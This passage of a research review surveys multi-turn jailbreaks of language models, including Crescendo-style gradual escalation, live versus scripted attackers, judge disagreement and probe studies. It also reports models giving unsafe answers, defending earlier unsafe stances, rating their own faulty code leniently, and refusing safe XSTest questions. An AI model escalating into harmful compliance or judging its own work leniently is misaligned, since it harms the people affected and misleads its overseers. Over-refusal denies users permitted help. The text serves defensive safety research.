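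Recovery examples teach a model to switch from harmful output to refusal, but they don't cover the reverse switch. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a harmful continuation placed after a refusal can draw the model back into harmful output. The paper attributes shallow alignment to a general tendency to stay consistent with the preceding text, which resembles the self-conditioning seen in running totals. On that view, learning to switch to refusal once is not enough, because the model needs to keep recognising harm throughout the reply.

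Studies of models' internal activity seem to conflict on whether a model still detects harm after it has begun a harmful answer. *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal activity before the reply began. After a compliant opening, the classifier's accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, but shows up clearly only when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Both findings can be true if the information is still available to the model but has little effect on the next word of an answer already in progress.

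This gives some reason for optimism about conversations, because the same marker comes before every new reply. A model that has just written something openly harmful may be more likely to refuse in its next turn than in its next sentence. In a gradual jailbreak, though, the earlier turns may contain nothing openly harmful to detect.

### Does recovery carry over to later turns?

Yuan and colleagues expected their method to extend to conversations with several turns but had not checked. Zhao and colleagues tested this with gradual jailbreaks of two to ten turns. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

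| Training | Prefilled opening | Gradual jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 51.1% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 21.3% |

Recovery examples nearly eliminated jailbreaks that used prefilled openings but barely reduced gradual jailbreaks. W-DOOR, Zhao and colleagues' own method, puts extra weight on the words that turn an answer towards refusal and penalises harmful answers. It did somewhat better but refused more often on XSTest (44.0%, up from 40.9%). Representation rerouting, which changes the model's internal activity on harmful content, was the weakest of the three against prefilled openings but by far the best against gradual jailbreaks, so resistance to one does not reliably predict resistance to the other. On Gemma-2-2B, recovery examples reduced gradual jailbreaks from 55.4% to 50.5% and W-DOOR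 reduced them to 34.7%, so how much protection carries over from prefilled openings to gradual jailbreaks also depends on the model.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked long and multi-turn histories. The type of history probably matters too. Recovery examples teach a model to stop after plainly harmful text, while a gradual jailbreak is designed to avoid such text until the end. Prateek Mittal, a co-author of the shallow-alignment paper, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment was necessary but not sufficient, and these results support his view.

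In October 2026, Li and colleagues retested W-DOOR on newer models with seven multi-turn attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks' average success rate was almost unchanged, at 59.3% with W-DOOR and 59.9% for the original model. The rate fell modestly on Gemma-3-1B, from 62.3% to 53.1%, and on Qwen-3.5-9B, from 56.4% to 49.9%.

Li and colleagues' own method, TRACE, reduced the average to about 27% on all three models, even though its training data was single-turn. It gives more weight to the words of a safe answer that lead up to a clear refusal, and it suppresses likely harmful words inside bad answers. On Llama, removing the weighting raised the average from 27.1% to 50.4%, while removing the suppression raised it only to 34.9%. Most of the benefit in later turns therefore came from the weighting of safe answers rather than the suppression of harmful words. TRACE also made the model more cautious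 in general, and refusals of safe XSTest questions rose from 5.5% to 17.2%.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) keeps the safety training concentrated near the start of each reply. The model first writes an assessment of the user's intent and a decision that governs the rest of the answer, instead of a stock refusal phrase. This may be a better use of the first few tokens in a gradual jailbreak, because the model can consider the whole conversation before it writes anything harmful.

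## How well do safety-trained models withstand gradual multi-turn jailbreaks?

The best-known gradual multi-turn jailbreak is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in 2024 in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. It starts with a harmless prompt and gradually escalates. In automated versions, a second language model writes the attacker's prompts, so researchers can run thousands of these conversations.

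In the same year, Li, Han and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that people attacking over several turns got forbidden output more than 70% of the time. Automated single-turn attacks had succeeded less than 10% of the time against the same defences. But the human attacks differed in both the attacker and the number of turns, so the comparison can't show how much the extra turns contributed.

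Studies from 2026 cover newer models and mostly use automated attackers. They still find high attack success rates against many models, although the measured rate for a single model can vary tenfold depending on the test.

### Replayed, scripted and live attacks

The easiest test to run replays a recorded attack and has the tested model write only the last reply. As in static-history training, another model may have written the earlier assistant turns, so a replay can miss the histories that the tested model would have produced itself.

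A scripted attack uses user messages written in advance. The model writes its own replies, so the conversation is self-generated, but the next user message is the same whether the model complied or refused. A live attacker reads each reply before writing the next message.

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 10,389 scripts, each two to six turns long, covering 2,665 harmful goals. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) runs five published attacks live, although three of them use messages planned in advance and revised only when an attempt goes badly.

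*MultiTurnPSB* (Sheoran and Hao, 2026) tested both approaches on the same model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each conversation began with one of 466 risky medical questions, such as a request for a diagnosis or a drug dose, and continued with three messages pressuring the model. In the scripted version, GPT-4o-mini wrote these follow-ups in advance. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini reworded each follow-up after reading the reply but had to use the same tactics in the same order. In the live version, it chose its tactics freely. GPT-4o-mini also scored each reply from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (a full violation), and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The last row of the table shows the results of the live test on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

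| Model and attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, scripted | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, reworded | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, live | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, live | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, rewording made almost no difference by the fourth turn, while letting the attacker choose its tactics freely added about 20 percentage points. Sheoran and Hao conclude that choosing the right kind of pressure matters far more than wording. However, about half of the live attacker's second messages only restated the request, and GPT-4.1-mini often still complied. Some of the live attacker's advantage may therefore come from persistence.

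A defence can also look stronger against scripted attacks than against live ones. Two of the studies tested NBF, a filter that tracks where a conversation is heading. Song and colleagues found that it cut the success rate of MultiBreak's scripts from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues found that the strongest live attack in MT-JailBench still succeeded 81.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 84.1% on Llama-3-70B with the filter, compared with 84.3% and 88.7% in their main test without it. The comparison isn't exact because the models and judges differ, but a live attacker, unlike a script, can try another message after the filter stops one.

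Scripted attacks can still be strong if they are well selected. Song and colleagues used fine-tuned models to write the scripts in MultiBreak, and kept those with a success rate of at least 75% across several open models and judges. On GPT-4.1-mini, these scripts succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 49.9% for a live attack called XTeaming that was given one attempt at each goal. A MultiBreak score therefore measures how well attacks that worked on some models transfer to another, and is a poor guide to how often a fresh attempt would succeed.

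### One turn compared with several

The broadest side-by-side comparison comes from Cisco, which tested 15 proprietary models from five companies and published the results in May 2026. Cisco sells AI security, and its post argues that companies need protection outside the model, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. These are some of its attack success rates:

| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
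|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (five models, versions 4.5 and 4.6) | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88.3%, with its reasoning mode off. Turning it on reduced the rate to 43.5%. Models that rarely failed on a single prompt could fail much more often over several turns. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold, and the Claude models' rates at least tripled.

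Nova 2 Lite's figure fell from 34.1% for single-turn attacks to 7.9% for multi-turn attacks, which is a reason to be careful with these pairs of figures. Extra turns can't make a model harder to attack, because an attacker can always open with a prompt that works in a single turn. The drop must come from which attacks Cisco used or how it counted them. Cisco used 2,006 single-turn prompts per model but an average of only about 97 multi-turn conversations, and the two sets may have covered different requests. Gradual escalation was also just one of five families of multi-turn attack in the test. Cisco describes both a fixed collection of attacks and an attacker who adapts to each reply, so it is unclear whether the conversations were scripted or live.

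The medical study by Sheoran and Hao allows a cleaner comparison of single-turn and multi-turn safety, because the first turn of each conversation is also a single-turn test with the same question and the same judge. On that turn, they found no significant difference between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. After three live follow-ups, 78.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's replies were unsafe, compared with 4.1% of Claude's.

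Claude seems to have detected the manipulation more often as the pressure continued. It explicitly pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Although 4.1% of fourth replies were unsafe, a larger share of conversations went wrong, nearly a third of them at the first question.

Claude also did worse when another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the follow-ups. Its second replies were unsafe 49.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-ups. The later turns of that experiment are unreliable because the attacking Claude increasingly refused to write attacks. It refused 54% of the time by the last turn, and the software passed these refusals on as if they were the user's messages.

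Other medical evidence resembles GPT-4.1-mini's results more than Claude's. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine dropped below 4.0 by the third turn.

Song and colleagues ran a small experiment that helps show what scripts achieve without heavy selection. They took 50 harmful requests from outside their benchmark, sent them unchanged to three models, and then had their attack generators turn the requests into longer conversations.

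| Model | Original request | 2–6 turns | 7–10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14.0% | 16.8% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 16.8% |

Extra turns raised the success rate on all three models, but the gains were modest, and the longest conversations weren't reliably the most successful. The single-turn figures are imprecise, since 8.0% of 50 requests is only four. On the full benchmark, one judge scored the same models at 68% to 83%, which suggests that much of the benchmark's difficulty comes from selecting scripts already known to work. The test also compares a plain single-turn request with a developed multi-turn attack, so an equally skilled single-turn attack would be a fairer baseline.

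### Attempts and judges

Multi-turn attackers often get more chances than single-turn ones. They may retry a message after a refusal, go back to an earlier turn or start a new conversation with a different approach. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues measured how much these extra chances matter, using 159 goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. First they gave each attack the settings from its original paper and up to 50 exchanges with the target model. Then they allowed at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

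They also varied the judge. Each attack comes with its own way of deciding whether it has succeeded, and the researchers compared that with a stricter rule under which three different judges had to agree. These are the success rates on GPT-5:

| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
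| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Chain of Attack succeeds against GPT-5 four times out of five with the original budget and judge, but one time in nine with the strict ones. Crescendo rises from last place to second under the strict conditions because neither change affects its success rate much. XTeaming and Crescendo were the two strongest attacks under these conditions on all four models in this comparison. Both write each message based on the conversation so far, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they make better use of the target's replies.

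Foot-In-The-Door's measured success rate fell by more than half when a simple yes-or-no judge from Chain of Attack replaced its own. Foot-In-The-Door's judge also decides only whether a reply is safe or unsafe, so it may count replies that are somewhat unsafe but fall short of the attacker's goal. Judges designed alongside an attack may fit that attack too well.

Requiring three judges to agree can also make models look safer than they are, because a successful attack isn't counted if any one judge misses it. The MultiBreak data show that such misses can be common. Song and colleagues compared two automated judges with human judges on a sample of answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A GPT judge agreed with the humans only 13.4% of the time. It never flagged an answer that the humans considered harmless, so it must have missed most of the harmful ones. Llama Guard, a model trained to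 classify unsafe text, agreed with the humans 77.2% of the time but flagged 60% of the harmless answers. The 60% figure is based on few cases, because the humans judged nearly all of the answers harmful.

The same GPT judge agreed with people 91.3% of the time on answers from GPT-4.1-mini. A judge's reliability therefore depends on which model wrote the answers, and comparisons between models can be wrong even when the same judge scores every model. The largest disagreement between judges was over GPT-5 on CoSafe, an older set of scripts, where attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time according to Llama Guard and 51.9% according to the GPT judge.

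Repeated attempts raise the success rate for scripts too. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 18.5% of the scripts in a collection called RedQueen succeeded on the first try, and 62.8% succeeded at least once in ten tries, as judged by Llama Guard. MultiBreak's scripts went from 74.8% to 88.4% on GPT-4.1-mini. Extra tries raised the success rate of the RedQueen scripts more than extra turns raised it in the experiment with 50 new requests. A fair comparison between single-turn and multi-turn attacks would give both the same number of tries, preferably counted in messages sent to the model.

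### Twenty-one models under the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models with Crescendo, XTeaming and a third attack that combines parts of both, keeping the budget and judge constant. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Crescendo | XTeaming | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 25.2% | 32.7% | 38.7% |
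| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.9% | 47.8% | 71.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.8% | 73.0% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |

The combined attack was the most successful on every model except the two from Anthropic. With the most successful of the three attacks for each model, success rates ranged from 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 99% for Ministral 3 8B, a small open model. XTeaming almost never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, so testing with that attack alone would have underestimated the model's vulnerability.

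These results fit reasonably well with other tests. Cisco also found the Claude models much harder to attack than Gemini 3 Pro, and Crescendo's 57.9% on Llama 3 8B is close to Zhao and colleagues' figure for gradual jailbreaks on the original version of that model. Newer models do better on the whole. For example, GPT-5's rates are less than half of GPT-4o's. But DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast are recent exceptions, so progress depends on the developer.

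MT-JailBench has no single-turn baseline, so its rates don't measure how much the extra turns contributed. For proprietary models, the rates may also reflect filters the company runs around the model, so they are an imperfect measure of safety training. Testing whether these attacks work because of the model's own earlier turns requires a different kind of experiment.

### How harmful are the answers?

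A high attack success rate can include many minor failures. In the live medical test, Sheoran and Hao counted 78.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's fourth replies as unsafe, but most of these were partial violations. Only 38 of the 466 conversations, or about 8%, had reached a full violation at that turn, up from 13 at the first turn.

The effect of pressure also varies by subject. Before the attacker applied any pressure, GPT-4.1-mini gave unsafe replies to 69.7% of questions asking for a diagnosis, and this rose to 84.8% by the fourth turn. For health misinformation, the rate rose from 15.0% to 83.8%. The misinformation results are much clearer evidence of what multi-turn pressure does, because the model already failed most of the diagnosis questions without it.

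MultiBreak covers a similarly wide range of harms. Nearly a quarter of its scripts ask for high-risk advice in regulated fields such as medicine and finance, and 7.5% concern weapons and hazardous substances. Song and colleagues tested two defences, NBF and X-Boundary. Both were better at stopping attacks about weapons, fraud and computer intrusion than attacks seeking risky advice, adult content or harmful speech. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle the most dangerous requests.

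Multi-turn attacks may also end with a milder request than they set out to make, in which case a model may answer it without having become any less safe. Song and colleagues checked for this by using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as numbers, to compare each conversation with its original goal. On a scale where 1 means the closest match, the average was 0.83 for conversations of two to six turns and 0.78 for seven to ten, so the longer ones strayed a little further.

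Judges can also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. The judge in the medical study received only the latest message and reply, so it couldn't detect when a reply completed something harmful that earlier turns had begun.

### Tests of finished products

A chatbot combines a model with the safeguards its developer has built around it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. An attack that Fable's filters block might therefore work on Mythos, even though both have had the same safety training.

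In a September 2026 system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1's results on its standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with the previous version's. In its discussion of cyber safeguards, it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. These findings can't be compared with the benchmark figures because neither is a multi-turn success rate. The benchmark figures cover older models and may not hold for these.

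The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested finished products in spring 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one test each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators sought help with a bombing in two of the tests and with an attack on the electrical grid in the other two. All four products' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing or removing information, but the investigators got around them. Within 12 hours, each product had given them information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. GAO notes that none of the information was new, but the products assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

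Four successes in four tests are not enough to estimate a success rate, and GAO does not identify which product gave which result. It also describes its methods only as common ways of bypassing safeguards, so the attacks may not all have been gradual. But adapting to the products' replies seems to have been decisive. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the report, Brinsa (2026) explains that the investigators started with prewritten prompts from research and government sources, which failed on all four products. They succeeded after improvising follow-ups based on the replies.

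OpenAI and GAO assessed the same conversation very differently. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's replies from the test and found that three, or less than 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO judged the information from the whole conversation and found it sufficient for an attack. Both assessments could be accurate, because a few bad replies may be all an attacker needs, and replies that are acceptable on their own can add up to a usable plan.

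## Are the model's own earlier turns what makes these jailbreaks work?

Exposure bias is only one possible explanation for a high success rate in gradual jailbreaks. By the end of the attack, the model is answering a history that it partly wrote itself, but that history also contains the attacker's messages, a subject that has shifted little by little, and often some earlier compliance, any of which could explain the failure. A static transcript could reproduce the cause if it lies in the content of the history, but if it matters that the model itself wrote the replies, a transcript from another source would lack that factor.

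### Four explanations and what they predict

The exposure-bias explanation is that the model's own replies lead to conversation histories its safety training did not cover, and that it handles these worse than similar histories written by someone else. A second possibility is that the model stays consistent with its earlier turns, so after going along with several requests it is more likely to go along with the next, much as wrong sums earlier in a conversation lead to more wrong sums.

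The earlier turns might also make the final request look innocent, such as another question in a discussion of history. Or the model may miss the user's intent because each message is acceptable alone and the messages are harmful only in combination. MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.) mentions both a harmless context and a cooperative stance as ways early turns can help an attack.

All four explanations predict that models fail more often late in a conversation. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change the history and see whether the failures go away.

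| Explanation | Another source rewrites the model's replies, keeping their content | Researchers hide the model's replies | Researchers merge the history into one user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar self-written history | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Fewer failures only if the assistant label matters |
| Consistency with earlier compliance | Little change | Fewer failures | Fewer failures if the model must take the replies as its own |
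| Harmless-looking context | Little change | Fewer failures if the replies supplied the context | Little change |
| Failure to add up intent | Little change | Little change | Little change, or fewer failures |

Only the rewriting test separates exposure bias from the other three explanations. The best available study of Crescendo used the other two tests.

### Crescendo inside an 8-billion-parameter model

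Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, compared the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct model with a version protected by circuit breakers. This defence, which appeared earlier under the name representation rerouting, learns from single requests and their replies. For harmful examples, training minimises

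$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},\,h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the reply inside the model at a chosen layer. The loss is 0 once the new list is at right angles to the original one. This interrupts a harmful answer, sometimes by turning it into gibberish. A second term keeps the model's internal activity on harmless examples close to what it was.

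The developers of circuit breakers found that single-turn attacks of kinds absent from the training data succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful goals, 20 attempts per goal, and up to ten turns and ten retries in each attempt. These succeeded 54.2% of the time against a model with circuit breakers and 64.2% against the ordinary model, so the defence that stopped nearly all the single-turn attacks lowered Crescendo's success rate by only ten percentage points.

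The two figures for the protected model come from different studies with different goals and judges, so the gap between them is only approximate. The benefit also varied by goal, with the jailbreak success rate falling from 55.6% to 7.1% for one weapon-related goal but only from 23.5% to 23.1% for one about making a drug. Zhao and colleagues saw a much larger drop when testing the same defence against other gradual jailbreaks. So some of the protection carries over to conversations, but how much depends on the attack.

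To find out why Crescendo gets through, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's internal activity. They kept the final harmful reply $r_n$ fixed and varied how many of the most recent exchanges came before it. If *p* stands for a user's message and *r* for a reply, the model read

$$x_k=(p_{n-k+1},\,r_{n-k+1},\,\dots,\,p_n,\,r_n)$$

The researchers then used a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to label each token of $r_n$ as harmful or harmless. They had trained it on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single exchanges, and it was more than 99% accurate on similar exchanges outside the training set.

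As *k* increased, the probe tended to label fewer tokens of the final reply as harmful, although the reply itself stayed the same. Most of the drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. When the researchers replaced the whole history with a direct request for the same content, the share of tokens labeled harmful rose considerably. They suggest that no message in a Crescendo attack is openly harmful enough to move the model's activity out of the region associated with harmless text. The model therefore complies at each step, and by the end it has everything it needs to write the forbidden answer.

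Adding history adds both the user's messages and the model's replies, so this result does not show which of them matters. Bullwinkel and colleagues then put the whole conversation into a single user message, without the markers that identify the assistant's turns. The probe's results were almost identical, and the protected model still gave the harmful answer in four of the five cases. More generally, attackers can often condense a multi-turn attack into one message.

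They also hid the model's earlier replies while it processed the final one. In some conversations, the probe then labelled more of the final reply as harmful. In others, hiding the replies made much less difference, and the researchers suspect that most of the influence came from the user's messages.

### What the two tests say about authorship

Moving Llama's earlier statements into a user's message made almost no difference to the attack. It should have weakened the attack if Llama had complied to stay consistent with what it had said, so this is good evidence that the assistant label contributed little in these conversations. But the statements kept Llama's wording, so the test can't rule out an effect of the model's own phrasing.

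Hiding the model's earlier replies removes both their content and their phrasing. Where this made little difference, who wrote them cannot have mattered much, because the model could no longer see them. Either content or phrasing could explain the cases where hiding them did make a difference. Content seems more likely, since a reply that discusses a dangerous subject as history or fiction provides the innocent setting the attacker wants, but the experiment does not prove this.

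The evidence also covers only one type of attack, two versions of one small model, and five conversations that the researchers chose because the attacks had worked. They reported only how hiding replies changed the probe's readings, so we don't know whether the model would have refused.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be responding to some difference other than harm between its training examples and Crescendo conversations. For example, none of its training examples included an earlier exchange, so the sharp drop after adding a single exchange could partly reflect the unfamiliar format.

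### Harmless context and scattered intent

A harmless opening exchange does not seem to be enough to make a model overlook an openly harmful request. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that uses a model's internal activity to decide when to intervene in an answer. The paper placed a harmless question on the same topic, with the model's answer, before each harmful request. The score of the component that detects a need to refuse fell only from 93.0% to 89.5%. One exchange is a very mild test, but the result suggests that Crescendo depends on the wording of the final request as well as on the context before it.

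*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared asking for a whole harmful objective at once with spreading the request across a simulated conversation. All three models tested gave much more harmful answers in the conversation. But the simulated user based each message on the model's earlier replies, so those replies could have contributed.

*AgentHazard* (2026) removes that possibility. It breaks harmful computer tasks into steps that each look acceptable on their own, and tests whether safety classifiers can spot the harm from the user's instructions alone. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the tasks after the first step. When the classifiers saw all the steps together, the best classifier flagged 27.0% of the tasks, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, flagged 15% to 17%.

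These inputs contained no assistant replies, so exposure bias cannot explain the failures. The classifiers also received all the steps in one piece of text, so they did not have to retain information from earlier turns. These results come from classifiers rather than chat models deciding whether to refuse, but they show that scattered intent is hard to detect even without a self-generated history.

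### Staying with an unsafe answer

Consistency with its earlier turns more plausibly explains how a model behaves once it has openly misbehaved. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi (2026) ran 450 attacks of 15 turns each on three small reasoning models, using the same attacking model throughout. They found that a model could settle on an unsafe stance early and defend it for the rest of the conversation, or repeat the same unsafe output until the end. In the condition that did not mention monitoring, 51% of replies were unsafe for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, 32% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 13% for a small Phi model.

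Kasu and colleagues also judged the models' written reasoning separately from their replies. In up to 13.8% of the Qwen model's turns, the reasoning was safe but the reply was not, and the reasoning in those turns often discussed the need to refuse. A pull towards repeating the previous answer fits these cases better than a failure to notice harm. The cases also suggest that reasoning offers less protection here than in the running-total experiment, where earlier mistakes hardly affected thinking models.

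This result may not apply directly to gradual jailbreaks. The attacker asked for dangerous information in its opening message, so the attack was barely gradual. All the conversations used one scenario, and written reasoning does not always reveal what determined the answer. Kasu and colleagues also did not replace the early unsafe replies to see whether the later ones improved, so the unsafe stance may have lasted because the attacker kept pressing the same weakness.

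In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) ran much longer attacks on three open models, using a second copy of each model as a persistent user. Across two harmful requests, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%. Over the same period, a safety classifier rated a growing share of the user's messages as safe.

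If only the latest message mattered, milder messages should have led to safer replies. Salmani and Lewis therefore think that earlier requests and concessions influenced the later answers, though they warn that the classifier may have missed indirect requests. The milder messages may also be partly a result of the model's compliance, since a user whose requests are being met has less need to be blunt.

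*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tests consistency more directly by giving the model a history of bad behavior that it did not write. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent has already taken three harmful actions, and the model chooses the next action from two safe and two unsafe options. Under a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe option. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose one in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%, although Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in a different order.

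Rodríguez Salgado then added an instruction to stay consistent with the earlier behaviour. The four models that had never chosen an unsafe action now chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. After three safe actions, none of the 17 models tested chose an unsafe one more than 8% of the time, so the instruction had little effect on its own. GPT-5.5 chose an unsafe action at most 3% of the time after one earlier unsafe action, but 76% of the time after two.

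So a harmful history from another source can lead a model to continue the harm if something else in the prompt also favours continuity. The history alone was not enough for the best-behaved models. But the scenarios are very different from a conversation. The user's message described the earlier actions, the safe options were easy to see, and Rodríguez Salgado turned off the models' reasoning where possible.

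### Do models treat their own replies differently?

Nothing described so far requires the model to have written its own earlier turns. But in experiments outside jailbreaking, models have responded differently to their own work.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate the risk or correctness of actions such as code changes, separately varying where the action appeared in the conversation and which model had produced it. When a user presented GPT-5's own code in a new conversation, GPT-5 rated a randomly chosen working change above a faulty one 99% of the time. When the code appeared as GPT-5's own earlier turn, this fell to 92%, mostly because GPT-5 rated faulty code higher. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, the figure was 99% in both positions.

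In another of their tests, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when it appeared as their own work. Only telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was generally strongest when the model had actually written the material and the material appeared in the assistant's turn, but models sometimes showed it toward actions from other sources too.

Khullar and colleagues' result is the best evidence that authorship can affect a safety judgement. If the same leniency applies during a jailbreak, a model might treat its last concession as less serious than it was, and so see less wrong with the next one. But the study did not test gradual jailbreaks, and rating an action when asked is a different task from deciding whether to refuse.

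Their results also seem to conflict with those of Bullwinkel and colleagues, who found that moving replies out of the assistant's turns changed almost nothing. Model size may be part of the reason. G. and Lindsey found that larger models reacted more strongly to their own text, so authorship could have little effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama even if it has more on a much larger model.

G. and Lindsey also replaced only the assistant turns in a conversation with another model's, keeping the format and the model reading the conversation the same. The internal patterns that tracked the reading model's uncertainty became almost unrelated to those for its own turns. But pushing the model's activity along those patterns hardly changed how uncertain its output was. Changing who wrote the earlier turns can therefore change a model's internal patterns without changing its behavior much.

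Models rarely mention such differences. In their study of inserted turns, Wang and colleagues also replaced assistant turns in public conversations and tested 14 models. Several could tell original turns from replacements better than chance when asked directly, but the models almost never mentioned the change when asked only to continue the conversation. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. In one example, Opus 4.5 received a history in which the assistant admitted to fraud. It said the earlier replies were not things it would say, and refused to help.

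Role labels can matter a great deal when a message is meant to redirect the model. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) interrupted models partway through their reasoning and added a short text asking them to reconsider. The text helped hardly more than letting the model continue from the same point when it was placed inside the model's own turn, but it corrected the reasoning much more often when it was sent as a new user message. The new message also made the model start a fresh reply, so the user label may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model's response may depend on who gives an instruction but very little on who supplied the background.

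### Removing the replies in ordinary tasks

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested hiding models' replies on a much larger scale, but on ordinary tasks. It took 2,973 conversations in which users revealed a task bit by bit, replaced every earlier assistant reply with a bare acknowledgement, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

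This small average combines large effects in opposite directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that involved calling software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. To check whether shorter histories explained the gains, Li and colleagues compared short acknowledgements with acknowledgements repeated to match the length of the original replies. In a sample of 264 conversations, the gain was 0.069 with the short version and 0.068 with the long one, so shortening the history did not explain the gains.

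On tasks scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because when the researchers repeated 60 edits that had seemed especially influential, only 72% gave the same kind of result all three times.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) likewise found that models often answer real users about as well without seeing their own past replies. If that were also true of refusals, the model's own earlier replies would be a minor cause of failure in most conversations and an important one in a few. However, both studies removed the replies themselves, so neither can separate the effect of what the replies said from the effect of the model having written them.

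### A prefix-swap ratio for refusals

The ratio that He and colleagues used for text quality has a natural counterpart for safety:

$$R=\frac{\text{failure rate after the model's own history}}{\text{failure rate after matched content from another source}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that authorship makes no difference. A value above 1 would mean that a model is less safe after its own words than after someone else's version of them, as exposure bias predicts, and a value below 1 would mean that it is safer.

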